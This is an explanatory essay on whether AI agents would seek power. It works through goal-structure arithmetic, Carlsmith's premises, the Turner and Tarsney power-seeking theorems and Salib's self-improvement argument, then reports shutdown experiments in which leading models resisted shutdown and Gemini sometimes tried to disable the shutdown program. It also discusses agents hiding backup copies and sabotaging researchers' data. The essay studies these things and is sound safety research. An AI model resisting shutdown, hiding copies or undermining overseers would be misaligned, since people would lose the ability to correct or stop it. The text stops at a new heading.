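A satisfiable goal has some outcome that leaves nothing more to gain. Suppose an agent has to print a report by Friday, a goal it will either meet or miss. Its chance of success is 95 per cent with the machines it has. Taking over more machines would raise this to 97 per cent, but if people notice and stop it, it will fail. If the risk of being stopped is 1 per cent, its chance of success is 0.99 × 0.97, or 96.0 per cent, so it does better to expand. If the risk is 5 per cent, its chance falls to 0.95 × 0.97, or 92.2 per cent, and it does better to leave the other machines alone. The two choices give the same chance of success when the risk is about 2.1 per cent.

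An agent with an unbounded goal always has more to gain. Suppose an agent values each additional paper clip equally, and the number it can make grows in proportion to its resources. It can keep one unit of resources for certain or try to seize a thousand, losing everything if it fails. A 10 per cent chance of success is worth 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 units on average, and even a 1 per cent chance is worth 10, so the agent gambles in both cases.

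An agent might also prefer more clips but value each additional one less than the last. If it scores x units of resources as x/(x + 1), one unit scores 0.5, a thousand units score 0.999, and no amount scores more than 1. The table shows how likely each agent must be to avoid defeat for expansion to be worth the risk, assuming defeat leaves it with nothing.

| Agent's goal | Value without expanding | Value if nobody stops it | Chance it needs |
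|---|---|---|---|
| Print the report | 0.95 | 0.97 | 97.9% |
| More clips, with value levelling off | 0.5 | 0.999 | 50.1% |
| More clips, all equally valuable | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The same defences can therefore deter one agent and barely affect another. But an agent whose score levels off would still take the thousand units if they came without risk. Caution can even be a reason to expand, because an agent may collect spare computers as insurance against losing what it has.

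An unbounded goal does not guarantee unlimited growth either, because another computer may cost more clips than it would add.

### Goals that never finish

An agent that wants one room clean doesn't care about dust next door, although it might want to use the computers there. A goal's limits in time matter at least as much as its limits in space, because some goals are easy to satisfy today but have no point at which they are complete.

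Suppose the agent has to keep the room clean without a break, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance that something disables it. More resources would cut that chance to 0.1 per cent. Expansion would then raise the chance of success from 99 to 99.9 per cent for a one-year job, and from about 37 to 90 per cent for a hundred-year job. If the agent has to take the resources before it starts, and fails if people stop it from taking them, the highest risk of being stopped that it would accept is 0.9 per cent for the one-year job and almost 60 per cent for the hundred-year job.

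A deadline removes much of an agent's reason to expand. An agent that cares much less about each successive year also has less reason to expand, since expansion usually takes resources now and brings benefits later.

### Can an agent ever be sure enough?

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) repeats Bostrom's argument that even a modest goal may not be safe. For example, an AI system might have to remove the dust from exactly one room without damaging the furniture. It can never be completely certain that no dust remains, so it may keep checking and use a large share of the world's resources.

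Suppose the system assigns a 1 per cent chance to having missed some dust, and each check cuts that probability by nine tenths. The probability falls to 0.1 per cent, then to 0.01 per cent, and never reaches zero. If checking has no downside and the system's only goal is to remove all the dust, it always has a reason to check again or to get better sensors.

But the gains from further checks shrink so fast that almost any competing concern will outweigh them. Suppose a clean room is worth 1,000 to the system and each check uses electricity that it values at 0.5. The first check is worth 9, the second 0.9 and the third only 0.09, so the system stops after two.

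Risk can also deter the system from expanding. If it is already 99.99 per cent sure that it has achieved its goal, expansion can raise that probability by at most 0.01 percentage points, so a plan with a greater chance of ruining the result is not worthwhile. This argument applies only if a failed attempt to expand could ruin the result. Once a room is clean, switching the system off will not make it dirty again, so a system whose only goal is a clean room risks nothing by trying to expand.

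The argument is therefore most worrying for a system that has finished its work, is still running and gives no weight to anything else. Its designers could make it shut down when the job is done, or give it a goal that rewards finishing sooner. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives the example of an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources or improve itself would delay the delivery.

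Designers could also tell the cleaning system that 99 per cent certainty is enough. The system would then have no reason to expand, but it could still do so, because a plan that seizes every computer in the building would also reach 99 per cent. They would need to make the system prefer adequate plans that use fewer resources.

### Useful, pursued or catastrophic

Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together when they discuss power-seeking AI:

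- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power.

An agent can benefit from more machines without seeking to expand without limit. More machines would help the agent with the report to print, as Goal Realization requires. It will pursue them if the risk is 1 per cent but not if the risk is 5 per cent, and when it does, it needs only enough to print the report. Unlike this agent, the clip maker with an unbounded goal might go on to seek control over everything.

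Thorstad points out that most people sometimes pursue money, but hardly anyone tries to rule the world. He thinks this is partly because people would fail, but also because they don't find world domination attractive.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state may seek power without destroying all its competitors, because it may care at least a little about the people who live in them. They are sympathetic to the idea that AI systems might likewise want power, but not enough to seek human extinction.

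### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument that Thorstad examines most closely comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. In outline, Carlsmith argues that by 2070:

1. People will be able to build powerful AI agents at an affordable cost.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
3. Building agents with the right goals will be much harder than building agents with the wrong goals that still look attractive to use.
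4. Some of the agents with the wrong goals will seek power over people in ways that have a high impact.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

An argument of this kind can matter even if every step is uncertain. Each of Carlsmith's six premises assumes the ones before it. If each had a 70 per cent chance of being true given the earlier ones, there would be about a 12 per cent chance that all six were true. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate of the overall risk to more than 10 per cent.

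Thorstad accepts that critics could attack several of these premises, but he concentrates on the step from wrong goals to power-seeking. Researchers often call a system misaligned if it has goals that people would not want it to have. He points out that this definition includes a system that is slightly too keen on people drinking green tea, even though nobody would expect such a system to take over the world.

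He describes two faults that would be bad enough. In what he calls catastrophic underweighting, the agent cares far too little about people losing power. In rapid swamping, it values something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs that loss.

Suppose human disempowerment ought to count as −1,000,000. An agent that counts it correctly, but adds 1 for every paper clip without limit, will accept it in exchange for a million and one clips. If the total value of clips could never exceed 1,000, that agent would never make this trade. But an agent that underweights disempowerment, counting it as only −10, would still accept it for eleven clips.

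Training does produce strange goals. Thorstad mentions an agent that was rewarded when it could see few unwatered tomatoes, and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, then chopped so fast in new surroundings that it destroyed the forest. He accepts that such mistakes will happen and that developers will miss some, but argues that no known example comes close to the fault needed for a catastrophe.

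This weakens Carlsmith's argument but doesn't defeat it. His argument requires only that some misaligned systems seek power, whereas Catastrophic Goal Pursuit concerns a wide range of intelligent agents. If developers release 10,000 systems and one in a thousand has a catastrophic fault, ten systems are dangerous even though Thorstad is right about the other 9,990.

Those ten systems would have to overcome people who could call on the other 9,990 for help, so Carlsmith's premise that the problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power becomes much harder to defend. The premise is easier to defend if the systems share their faults. Ten thousand copies of one model may have the same goal, in which case either all or none are dangerous. Many systems might also together take more control than people can safely lose, even if each sought only a little.

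Thorstad's objection is strongest against people who expect any misalignment to lead to catastrophe. It is weaker against those who put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent, because the failure of an argument that catastrophe is likely does not show that it is very unlikely. They still have to explain why serious faults are reasonably likely, and not just minor ones such as a preference for green tea.

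### What if goals were random?

Gallow approaches the question by imagining a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires nobody knows. Like Thorstad, he first distinguishes between what would help an agent achieve its aims and what the agent is likely to pursue. Being a billionaire might help Gallow with his own aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take too much time and he might fail.

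People have told him that gathering resources would cost a superintelligent agent much less. He replies that a cost is something an agent does not want, so they are assuming something about what Sia wants.

He then supposes that Sia's desires are random. Every possible outcome gets a score, no outcome has a higher expected score than any other, and the scores are independent of one another. Sia chooses the plan whose outcomes have the highest average score, weighted by probability. Given any two plans, she is as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one makes her rich.

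When Sia has three or more plans to choose from, some are more likely to score highest than others. A plan that could lead to many outcomes gets an average of many random scores, which is usually middling, while a plan with one certain outcome gets a single random score, which can be very high or very low. Sia is therefore somewhat more likely to choose plans that leave less to chance. In one of Gallow's illustrations, her probabilities of choosing each of three plans are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

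Sia also tends to keep her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and choose between prizes A and B, or change them in a way that will make her choose A. If she changes them, the only possible outcome is getting A with altered desires. If she keeps them, she can choose between getting A and getting B with her current desires. If the values she assigns to these three outcomes come from the same random distribution, then two thirds of the time her favorite will be one in which she keeps her desires.

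The same reasoning supports keeping choices open. If Sia can take one prize today or wait and choose from nine others later, today's prize has only a one in ten chance of being her favourite.

Gallow argues that a preference for later choices differs from a preference for survival. Suppose Sia, an agent with random desires, can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of death. If she plays and survives, she gets the same choice again. Because roulette leads to more possible choices, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, other things being equal.

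Gallow doesn't think any of these tendencies makes catastrophe the default. Other agents force Sia to make decisions, so a world without people might give her fewer choices. Even if a tendency makes one choice more likely than another, both may still be unlikely. For example, if asked for a number between one and a billion, Gallow is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but he probably won't say either.

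Gallow's argument is a good reply to anyone who claims to predict a takeover without assuming anything about an agent's goals. But random scores are a poor model of most goals that people can describe. An agent that likes a world with 1,000 paper clips will probably like one with 1,001 even more, but Gallow's assumptions rule out such patterns. When goals have patterns like this, resources that help make more of something are useful for many goals.

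Developers don't choose goals at random either. A company may want an agent to increase sales or finish research quickly, and money and computers help with both. It may also train the agent to obey the law and leave other people's computers alone. Gallow says it is fair to doubt that an agent trained for a task would have random desires, and he assumes random desires only for the sake of argument. So we can infer little from his results about how often the goals developers produce will favour expansion.

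### Why an AI might not trust its successor

Expansion can also threaten the agent that begins it. A paper-clip AI might build a stronger system to collect steel, and that system might then take apart the computers its maker runs on. Salib argues that a capable AI would foresee this danger and hesitate to improve itself, for the same reasons that people worry about AI.

Giving the successor the same goal may not stop the two systems from competing. If the goal is "maximise the clips that I make", it covers only each system's own output, so even an exact copy would be a rival for metal. Salib expects such self-referring goals to be common, because training usually has to reward a system for what it does itself.

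Suppose instead that both systems earn rewards for every clip, whoever makes it. The original may have learned during training to value bending metal, because that was how it made clips. Its successor may discover that casting is faster and come to value casting. The successor then makes more clips, but by the original's values it wastes metal that could have been bent.

In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Salib, posting as petersalib, argues that an AI that rewrites its own code still faces the problem, because the altered system might have new goals and would want to keep them.

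In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib thinks an AI will probably recognise the danger of improving itself first, then learn how to do it, and only later learn to make a successor share its goals. It would then choose to wait at roughly human ability rather than improve itself. If it could make successors share its goals before it could improve itself, it would have no reason to wait.

How much the risk of a disloyal successor restrains an AI depends on its goal. Suppose an AI with an unbounded goal can make one unit of paperclips alone, while a successor would make ten units if it shared the goal and destroy everything if it didn't. The AI should build the successor if the chance that it is loyal exceeds 10 per cent. Now suppose an AI has a 95 per cent chance of meeting a satisfiable goal alone, and a 99 per cent chance with a loyal successor. It should build the successor only if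 it is at least about 96 per cent sure of its loyalty. Salib's argument is therefore strongest for AIs that had little reason to expand anyway, and weaker for those with unbounded goals.

Unreliable copies raise a similar problem. If each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of turning against the original, the chance that a hundred copies all stay loyal is only 37 per cent. The risk of betrayal is serious if one disloyal copy can ruin the plan, but if a disloyal copy only wastes its own computer, the original still has 99 loyal copies on average.

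Errors can also build up when copies make further copies. If 1 per cent of the copies with the original goal lose it in each generation, 74 per cent of copies will still have it after thirty generations. If 5 per cent lose it each time, only 21 per cent will. An agent that foresees this could make every copy directly from the original and check each one. A virus has no goal for its offspring to abandon, so it has no such reason to restrict how it is copied.

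Salib considers faster hardware a relatively limited and low-risk way for an AI to improve itself, though he warns that running much faster might change what it wants. His argument therefore applies more to building a different mind than to gathering computers. An AI that feared successors might still want many machines for itself.

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues instead that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. That holds if the improved AI keeps its original goal, but Salib's point is that it might not.

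In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler also challenge Salib's premise, arguing that an agent can be perfectly rational about means and ends without preserving its goals. If they are right, rationality alone won't make an AI refuse an improvement that might change its goals. It might still refuse if it judged the improvement by its current goals.

Even an AI that did refuse might still do harm. Salib suggests that AIs trying to avoid being replaced could sabotage human researchers by corrupting their data, adding errors to their code or damaging their hardware. People would still have to stop such an AI, even though it would not be trying to expand.

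## Do the mathematical theorems show that agents will seek power?

Gallow asked what a planner with random desires would do. Several researchers have proved theorems about a similar question, and the best-known theorems suggest that most goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. The dispute is more about what the theorems imply for AI systems that people might actually build than about the proofs.

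### Two doors

Most of these theorems model an agent's choices as a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent is in one of a finite number of states and picks an action. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A reward function, R, assigns each state a number, which is the reward the agent receives whenever it is in that state. A policy specifies an action for every state, and an optimal policy gives the agent the most reward over time.

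An agent may value later rewards less than immediate ones. The discount rate, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as a reward now. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its full value. An agent with γ close to 1 is very patient.

Suppose a robot stands in a corridor with two doors. The left door leads to a cupboard, where it switches off for good. The right door leads to a lobby, from which it must enter a library, a kitchen or a workshop and stay there forever. Nobody knows the robot's goal, so we treat each state's reward as a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the others.

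If the robot is very patient, practically only the final state matters. Each of the four possible final states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so switching off is best a quarter of the time.

A less patient robot also cares about the reward in the lobby. The chance that switching off is best is then 1/2 − γ/4. If the robot looks only one step ahead, it just compares the cupboard with the lobby, and the chance is 50 per cent. If γ is 0.9, the chance is 27.5 per cent. In this example, switching off is less likely to be best when the robot looks further ahead.

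### A definition of power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Their formula is:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The symbols mean the following:

- s is the agent's present state, and γ is the discount rate.
- R(s) is the reward for being in s now. The formula subtracts it because the agent can no longer do anything about it.
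- V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an agent with reward function R would expect if it started in s and followed an optimal policy.
- E means the average over all the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by how probable each one is.
- (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step, so that it does not grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

In the cupboard, the robot gets the same random reward at every step. A random number between 0 and 1 averages 0.5, so the cupboard's power is 0.5. In the lobby, the robot can choose the best of three random rewards, which averages 0.75. If there were a hundred rooms, the lobby's power would be about 0.99. The first few options therefore add the most. Going from one final state to three raises power by 0.25, and going from three to a hundred raises it by only 0.24.

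Which state has the most power depends on which reward functions go into the average. If the only possible reward function gave 1 to the cupboard and 0 to everything else, the cupboard would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a way to compare states that did not depend on one choice of probabilities for the reward functions.

### What "most" means

Their solution is to shuffle a reward function's numbers among the states. Suppose the robot's four final states have rewards of 10, 6, 3 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign these numbers. The cupboard gets the 10 in six of them, and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18. The same is true of any four different numbers, so there is no need to assume that rewards are uniformly random.

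Turner and colleagues say that a comparison holds for "most" reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its shuffled versions support the comparison as contradict it. Because a tie is enough, "most" can be weaker here than in ordinary speech. They state the definition for probability distributions over reward functions, but it also covers a single known reward function.

They then prove two main results:

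- **States with more options have more power.** Suppose that, after swapping the labels of some states, the agent can do everything from state s that it could do from state s′. Then s has at least as much power as s′ for most reward functions. In the example, we can swap the cupboard with the library. Staying in the library then matches staying in the cupboard, and the kitchen and workshop are extra.
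- **Keeping options open tends to be optimal.** Suppose one action leads to a part of the environment that contains a relabelled copy of the part another action leads to, and the agent can reach those parts only by taking one of these actions. Then the first action is optimal at least as often as the second for most reward functions.

Real environments rarely contain such exact copies. For agents that care only about their average reward over unlimited time, Turner and colleagues prove a version that applies more widely. If these agents could settle in any of several states, then whichever one we pick, they tend to settle in a different one. Shutdown is usually one state that an agent can never leave, so these agents tend to avoid it.

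For example, Pac-Man dies if he runs into a ghost on his left, but can reach thousands of other situations if he goes elsewhere. Going left is therefore worse under most reward functions, although most of them are nothing like the game's usual score.

The action that leads to more power is not always optimal. In another of their examples, one route leads to a place from which the agent can reach three final states, and the other leads more directly to a place from which it can reach two of those three. With random rewards, the first place has a power of 0.75 and the second 0.67. But the first route is a detour unless the agent wants the third state, so it is optimal only a third of the time.

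### Agents that make mistakes

Trained agents are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues point out that nobody would say a person buying a lottery ticket has the power to win, even though some choice of ticket would win. They therefore suggest measuring an agent's power by the best policy it knows.

In their example, an agent can reach two final states by going left and three by going right, but two of the three on the right each require one specific action out of an astronomically large number. Until the agent finds those actions, the left is more useful, because it has two options there and only one on the right. With random rewards, the agent's power is 0.5 if it knows nothing and acts at random, 0.75 once it can reach three of the five final states, and 0.83 once it can reach all five. An agent can therefore gain power in this sense just by learning, without taking anything from anyone.

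*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality. It simplifies Pac-Man's choice to three outcomes: dying, eating a cherry or eating an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Dying is best in two of them, and eating a fruit is best in the other four.

A decision-maker is retargetable if changing a setting, such as its reward function, can change the kind of outcome it chooses. If we can turn every setting that leads to outcome A into n different settings that lead to some outcome in a set B, without counting the same setting twice, then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has five possible first moves, one of which is down. If a program picks whichever first move has the highest reward, at least four times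 as many settings lead it to pick one of the other moves as lead it to pick down.

This result covers many kinds of decision-maker, including one that always chooses the outcome it values least, but not a program that chooses death whatever its settings are. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more useful training methods will be more retargetable, because developers want to be able to direct a system towards many different tasks.

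The result is broad partly because its definition of power-seeking requires very little. A program that chooses at random among the three outcomes survives two times in three, but it isn't trying to gain power. The count shows which outcomes are common across settings, but predicting what an agent will do about an obstacle also requires knowing how it makes decisions.

### Agents that have been through training

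Training gives people some information about an agent's goal, so counting over every possible reward function is no longer appropriate. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended this line of work to trained agents in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad says that their paper and Turner's support claims about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but not claims about the pursuit of power itself.

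The effect of training depends on how the agent values things it has never encountered. Suppose training has made the patient robot value the cupboard at 0.9, but all three rooms are new to it and their rewards are still random. Switching off is best if all three rewards are below 0.9, which has a probability of 0.9³, or about 73 per cent. With a hundred new rooms, the probability falls to about 1 in 38,000.

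But that assumes the rewards are independent. If the robot valued all the new rooms equally, switching off would be best 90 per cent of the time, however many rooms there were. So many new options make shutdown unattractive to an agent only if they differ in ways that matter to its goal.

### Taking resources from a region

The theorems discussed so far concern which states an agent would choose. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, presents an earlier model that comes closer to literal expansion. As Thorstad describes it, the model divides the universe into regions. At each step, the agent decides how many resources to put into each region and what to do there, and these investments may produce more resources for later steps. The agent's goal is to maximize total value across all regions and steps.

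Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a way of acting in a region a "cheap lunch" if it always returns the resources the agent put in and sometimes produces more. An agent that doesn't care what happens in a region loses nothing by taking a cheap lunch there. If the extra resources would let it do better elsewhere, every optimal strategy extracts resources from that region. The same is true for an agent that does care about the region, if it would gain more elsewhere than it could possibly lose there.

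They illustrate this with a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a 1 to get a unit of energy, which leaves a useless X, or spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose people live in a region of a hundred 1s, and another region has a hundred 0s. The agent values each 1 at one point where people live and at three points elsewhere. Burning a 1 where people live loses the agent one point, and using the energy to turn a 0 into a 1 in the other region gains it three, so it burns all hundred. If it valued each 1 where people live at five points, it would not burn them to create 1s in the other region.

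The second agent might still do harm. If the human region also had some 0s, the agent would use whatever energy it could get elsewhere to turn them into 1s. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that such an agent never leaves the human region alone, and that the result is unlikely to suit people because their preferences are so complicated.

Thorstad replies that the designers choose how much the agent values each region, and that nothing in the model shows they would choose badly. He also thinks the problem is old, because moral philosophers have long debated when it is right to take from some people to benefit others. He suggests several remedies, such as limiting how much value an agent can gain, making it averse to risk, or having it ignore plans that people would probably consider catastrophic. The last remedy depends on the agent predicting people's judgements well, including about plans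 unlike any they have seen.

The model also leaves open whether an agent could gain more resources from any real region than it would use up in taking them. If people fought to keep their resources, the agent might use up more than it gained. Benson-Tilsen and Soares do show that anyone who concludes that an indifferent agent would leave people alone has to argue that their resources would not be worth what the agent would use up to take them.

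### Three objections from Thorstad

Thorstad argued earlier that resources can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing them to a catastrophic extent. In his 2026 paper, he raises three objections to Turner's theorems.

He calls one of them premise shifting. The theorems are about avoiding shutdown, but the worry is that AI systems will take power from humanity. If a system were already trying to do that, its resistance to shutdown would help explain why people couldn't stop it, but not why it was trying. Turner and colleagues do conjecture that very patient agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad points out that they offer little argument for this, and that an agent could equally want power in their sense to save the whales.

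The best reply is that resistance to shutdown is a serious problem even if the agent has no wish to rule anyone. The off switch is one of the main ways to stop unwanted expansion, and an agent that resists it has already taken some control away from people. But the agent might resist shutdown just by hiding a backup copy. To show that it would go further, someone would have to explain why a hidden copy wasn't enough.

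Thorstad's second objection is that designers could easily remove the threat. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. Suppose the robot's cupboard leads to a hundred such states, and the three rooms stay as they were. The robot could now settle in any of 103 states, so one of the harmless ones is best about 97 per cent of the time (100/103). Most robots would then go into the cupboard, by the same reasoning that predicted they would resist shutdown.

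Someone who accepts this result has to accept that teaching agents about Dreamland would solve the problem. It is more natural to say that a clever agent would see the hundred states as much the same. But then we can't simply count states, and the original result is in doubt too. The numbers for a patient robot depend on which states it treats as different:

| States the robot values alike | Chance that the cupboard is best |
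|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| All 100 Dreamland states | 25% |
| All 100 Dreamland states, and also all three rooms | 50% |

Defenders of the theorems can reply that some differences between states matter to many goals and others to very few. Many goals that developers would train into an agent depend on what happens in the outside world, which an agent in Dreamland cannot affect, but hardly any depend on which sheep it is counting. This seems to be the right answer, but it replaces a count of states with a judgement about which goals are realistic, and the theorems were attractive because they seemed to avoid such judgements.

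Thorstad's third objection is that we can learn little about how an agent will behave by shuffling its goals. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. If we shuffled these numbers, a crime would come out best in 18 of the 24 arrangements. But that doesn't make him likely to commit one, because he acts on the values he has and was very unlikely to end up with the shuffled ones. Adding more crimes to the list would reduce the share of arrangements in which helping her comes out best, without making her any less safe.

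The number of alternatives to shutdown does matter if training leaves a goal partly to chance. Suppose training makes an agent willing to shut down, as intended, 95 per cent of the time, and gives it random rewards otherwise. If the agent has three alternatives to shutdown, it will accept shutdown about 96 per cent of the time (0.95 + 0.05/4). If it has a million, it will accept about 95 per cent of the time. The total barely changes, but when training fails, an agent with three alternatives still accepts shutdown a quarter of the time, while an agent with a million almost never does.

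### How Turner has read his own results

Turner and colleagues accept part of this third objection. They note that they count all shuffled reward functions equally, while designers usually try to specify a good one, though avoiding the bad ones may still be hard. They also say that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

Turner drew a stronger conclusion in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022). He predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. He estimated that, unless the field changed course, there was about a 70 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years, but said he would not set out the full case for that figure in the thesis.

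Turner is more cautious about reward functions in his paper with Tadepalli. In a footnote, they say they are using the term loosely when they use it to describe a trained agent's goals. They cite Turner's argument that reward changes a network during training but does not ensure that the network will pursue reward in new situations. If that is right, even a theorem about most reward functions would not directly apply to most trained agents. This problem affects the retargetability result less, because that result requires only that changing the reward function changes what the trained agent does. Researchers would have to test whether real training methods work that way.

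### Power without counting states

Tarsney avoids some of these problems with a different model. His agent faces a series of choices and chance events that ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. At any point, each strategy the agent could follow gives every outcome a probability, and this list of probabilities is called a lottery. The agent has more power when it can choose from a wider set of lotteries.

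He assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and that its utility function is random. No outcome is more likely than another to be a favourite, no utility function is impossible, and the agent practically never values everything equally. He then compares four ways in which one position can be more powerful than another:

| What the stronger position offers | What an agent with a random goal does |
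|---|---|
| Every lottery the weaker one offers, and some others | Is more likely to choose the stronger position |
| Room to improve on the weaker one's lotteries in every direction | Is practically certain to choose it |
| Every lottery the weaker one offers, and some others, but only after some outcomes swap labels | Is at least as likely to choose it as the weaker one |
| Room to improve in every direction, but only after some outcomes swap labels | Is more likely to choose it |

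The second row is the strongest result. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely and the agent cannot change their probabilities. With more money, it could move ten percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. Whatever it prefers, it is better off with the money and would accept some risk to get it. For example, if it cares about only one outcome, the money raises the chance of that outcome from 33.3 to 43.3 per cent, so it would accept up to a 23 per cent risk of reducing that chance to zero.

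The first row supports the claim that survival is useful. An agent that stays on could choose to do nothing, which Tarsney suggests would lead to roughly the same results as being off, or it could do something else. Dreamland poses no difficulty here because, if outcomes are about the outside world, entering it leaves the agent with just one lottery, however many things it can do there.

But staying on and doing nothing doesn't always have the same result as being off. If the archivist would install a better program once the old agent is gone, the old agent can't bring that about by sitting idle.

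An agent can also have power in Tarsney's sense without reducing anyone else's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by suggesting it, so each has absolute power over the pizza. When people want different things and won't give way, power becomes at least partly competitive, and one side's gain may be the other's loss.

### Which kind of power?

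Tarsney's warning that options cannot always be ranked by power rests on a proof, which uses a choice between two kinds of control. With ten possible outcomes, it works like this:

- **Veto:** the agent rules out one outcome, and the other nine are equally likely.
- **Boost:** the agent makes one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, so its chance is 25 per cent and each of the others has a chance of about 8 per cent.

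Suppose an agent is happy with nine outcomes and dreads the tenth. The veto gives it a 100 per cent chance of a good result and the boost gives it about 92 per cent, so it picks the veto. Another agent wants one outcome and doesn't care about the rest. The veto gives it an 11 per cent chance of getting that outcome and the boost gives it 25 per cent, so it picks the boost. Neither option is more powerful for every goal, so we can't use power to predict which one an agent with an unknown goal will choose.

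Most real choices involve similar trade-offs. An AI system that rents more servers may have less money for other things and attract more attention. Tarsney therefore thinks the general truth about power may predict little about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people cannot get everything they want and seeking power is risky.

He expects it to predict more about an agent that has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because such power would put nearly any outcome within its reach and the choice between kinds of control would hardly matter. Suppose such power would give any agent a 99 per cent chance of achieving its goal, and a failed attempt to gain it would leave the agent with no chance. The agent with an 11 per cent chance would accept up to an 89 per cent risk of failure, while an agent that already had a 95 per cent chance would accept only about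 4 per cent.

An agent might also dislike power-seeking in itself. Tarsney accepts that no goal would then be certain to attract every agent. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, such a dislike is no more likely than a liking for power, so the weaker results might still hold. But developers who train a system to respect human control do know something about it, though how much they can rely on that knowledge depends on how well the training worked.

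### What the theorems leave to assumption

The theorems prove that an agent can have a reason to stay switched on and keep its options open without having human-like ambition. In the models, both help with a wide range of goals, because an agent with more options can usually do better by its own standards. A machine could therefore resist shutdown even if no one gave it a survival instinct.

Predicting what a particular AI system will do requires further assumptions about which goals its training is likely to produce, which outcomes it treats as different, and how closely its behaviour follows its goals. It also requires knowing what people would do to stop it. Tarsney thinks it would be most interesting to calculate how likely an agent is to seek power when it has only a limited chance of success and failure would be very bad for it. That would require well-founded probabilities for the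 agent's possible goals, and he leaves finding them to future research.

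## Do present AI agents work around obstacles unasked?

Nobody has well-founded probabilities for the goals of AI agents, but researchers can watch what agents do when something gets in their way. Such observations concern propensity, which is what a system tends to do without being told to, rather than capability, which is what it can do when told to. For example, an experimenter can test a model's capability by telling it to copy itself to another computer, and its propensity by giving it maths problems and then announcing that it is about to shut down.

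People usually want an agent to get around obstacles. If a web page is down, a good research assistant looks for the facts elsewhere. How worrying a workaround is depends on whether the agent met the obstacle during an assigned task, whether it sought more resources or copies than the task needed, whether it knew people had forbidden what it did, and whether a simpler explanation fits.

### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

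In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave language models maths problems to fetch one at a time. Partway through, the model received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad reports that, of thirteen leading models tested, the three most capable (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

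He does not find this surprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. When Palisade told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the instructions added that the model should shut down even if this interfered with its task, Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time. Its resistance fell to 2 per cent only when the instructions gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

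A team at Google DeepMind built its own version of the test and ran each variant 1,000 times on the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* gives these results:

| What the model was told | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the notice arrived | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may come, and you must comply | 84% |
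| Complying matters more than anything else, and here is how to do it | 100% |
| The same, and you will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Shut down, but only after you have handed in your answers | 100% |

The team counted anything except immediately asking for the next problem as a failure to comply, so the 93 per cent of runs counted as failures were not all sabotage. The model often just tried to hand in its answers early or save its work. Palisade had counted only successful resistance. Even so, in some of the runs where Gemini knew that it had to comply, it tried to disable the shutdown program.

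The instructions that produced full compliance made two changes at once, putting shutdown first and telling the model to accept it by asking for the next problem. The researchers had noticed that Gemini sometimes did nothing as a way of accepting shutdown, so some of the apparent resistance was probably a misunderstanding of how to comply. The same instructions also worked on o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, in more than 500 runs. The researchers did not test them on Grok 4, the model that had resisted most.

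An agent with a perfect score over 1,000 runs could still fail up to about 0.3 per cent of the time. If people shut down 100,000 such agents a day, as many as 300 might resist. The team says that resistance could reappear in a larger sample or a slightly different test.

### Survival for its own sake, or for the task?

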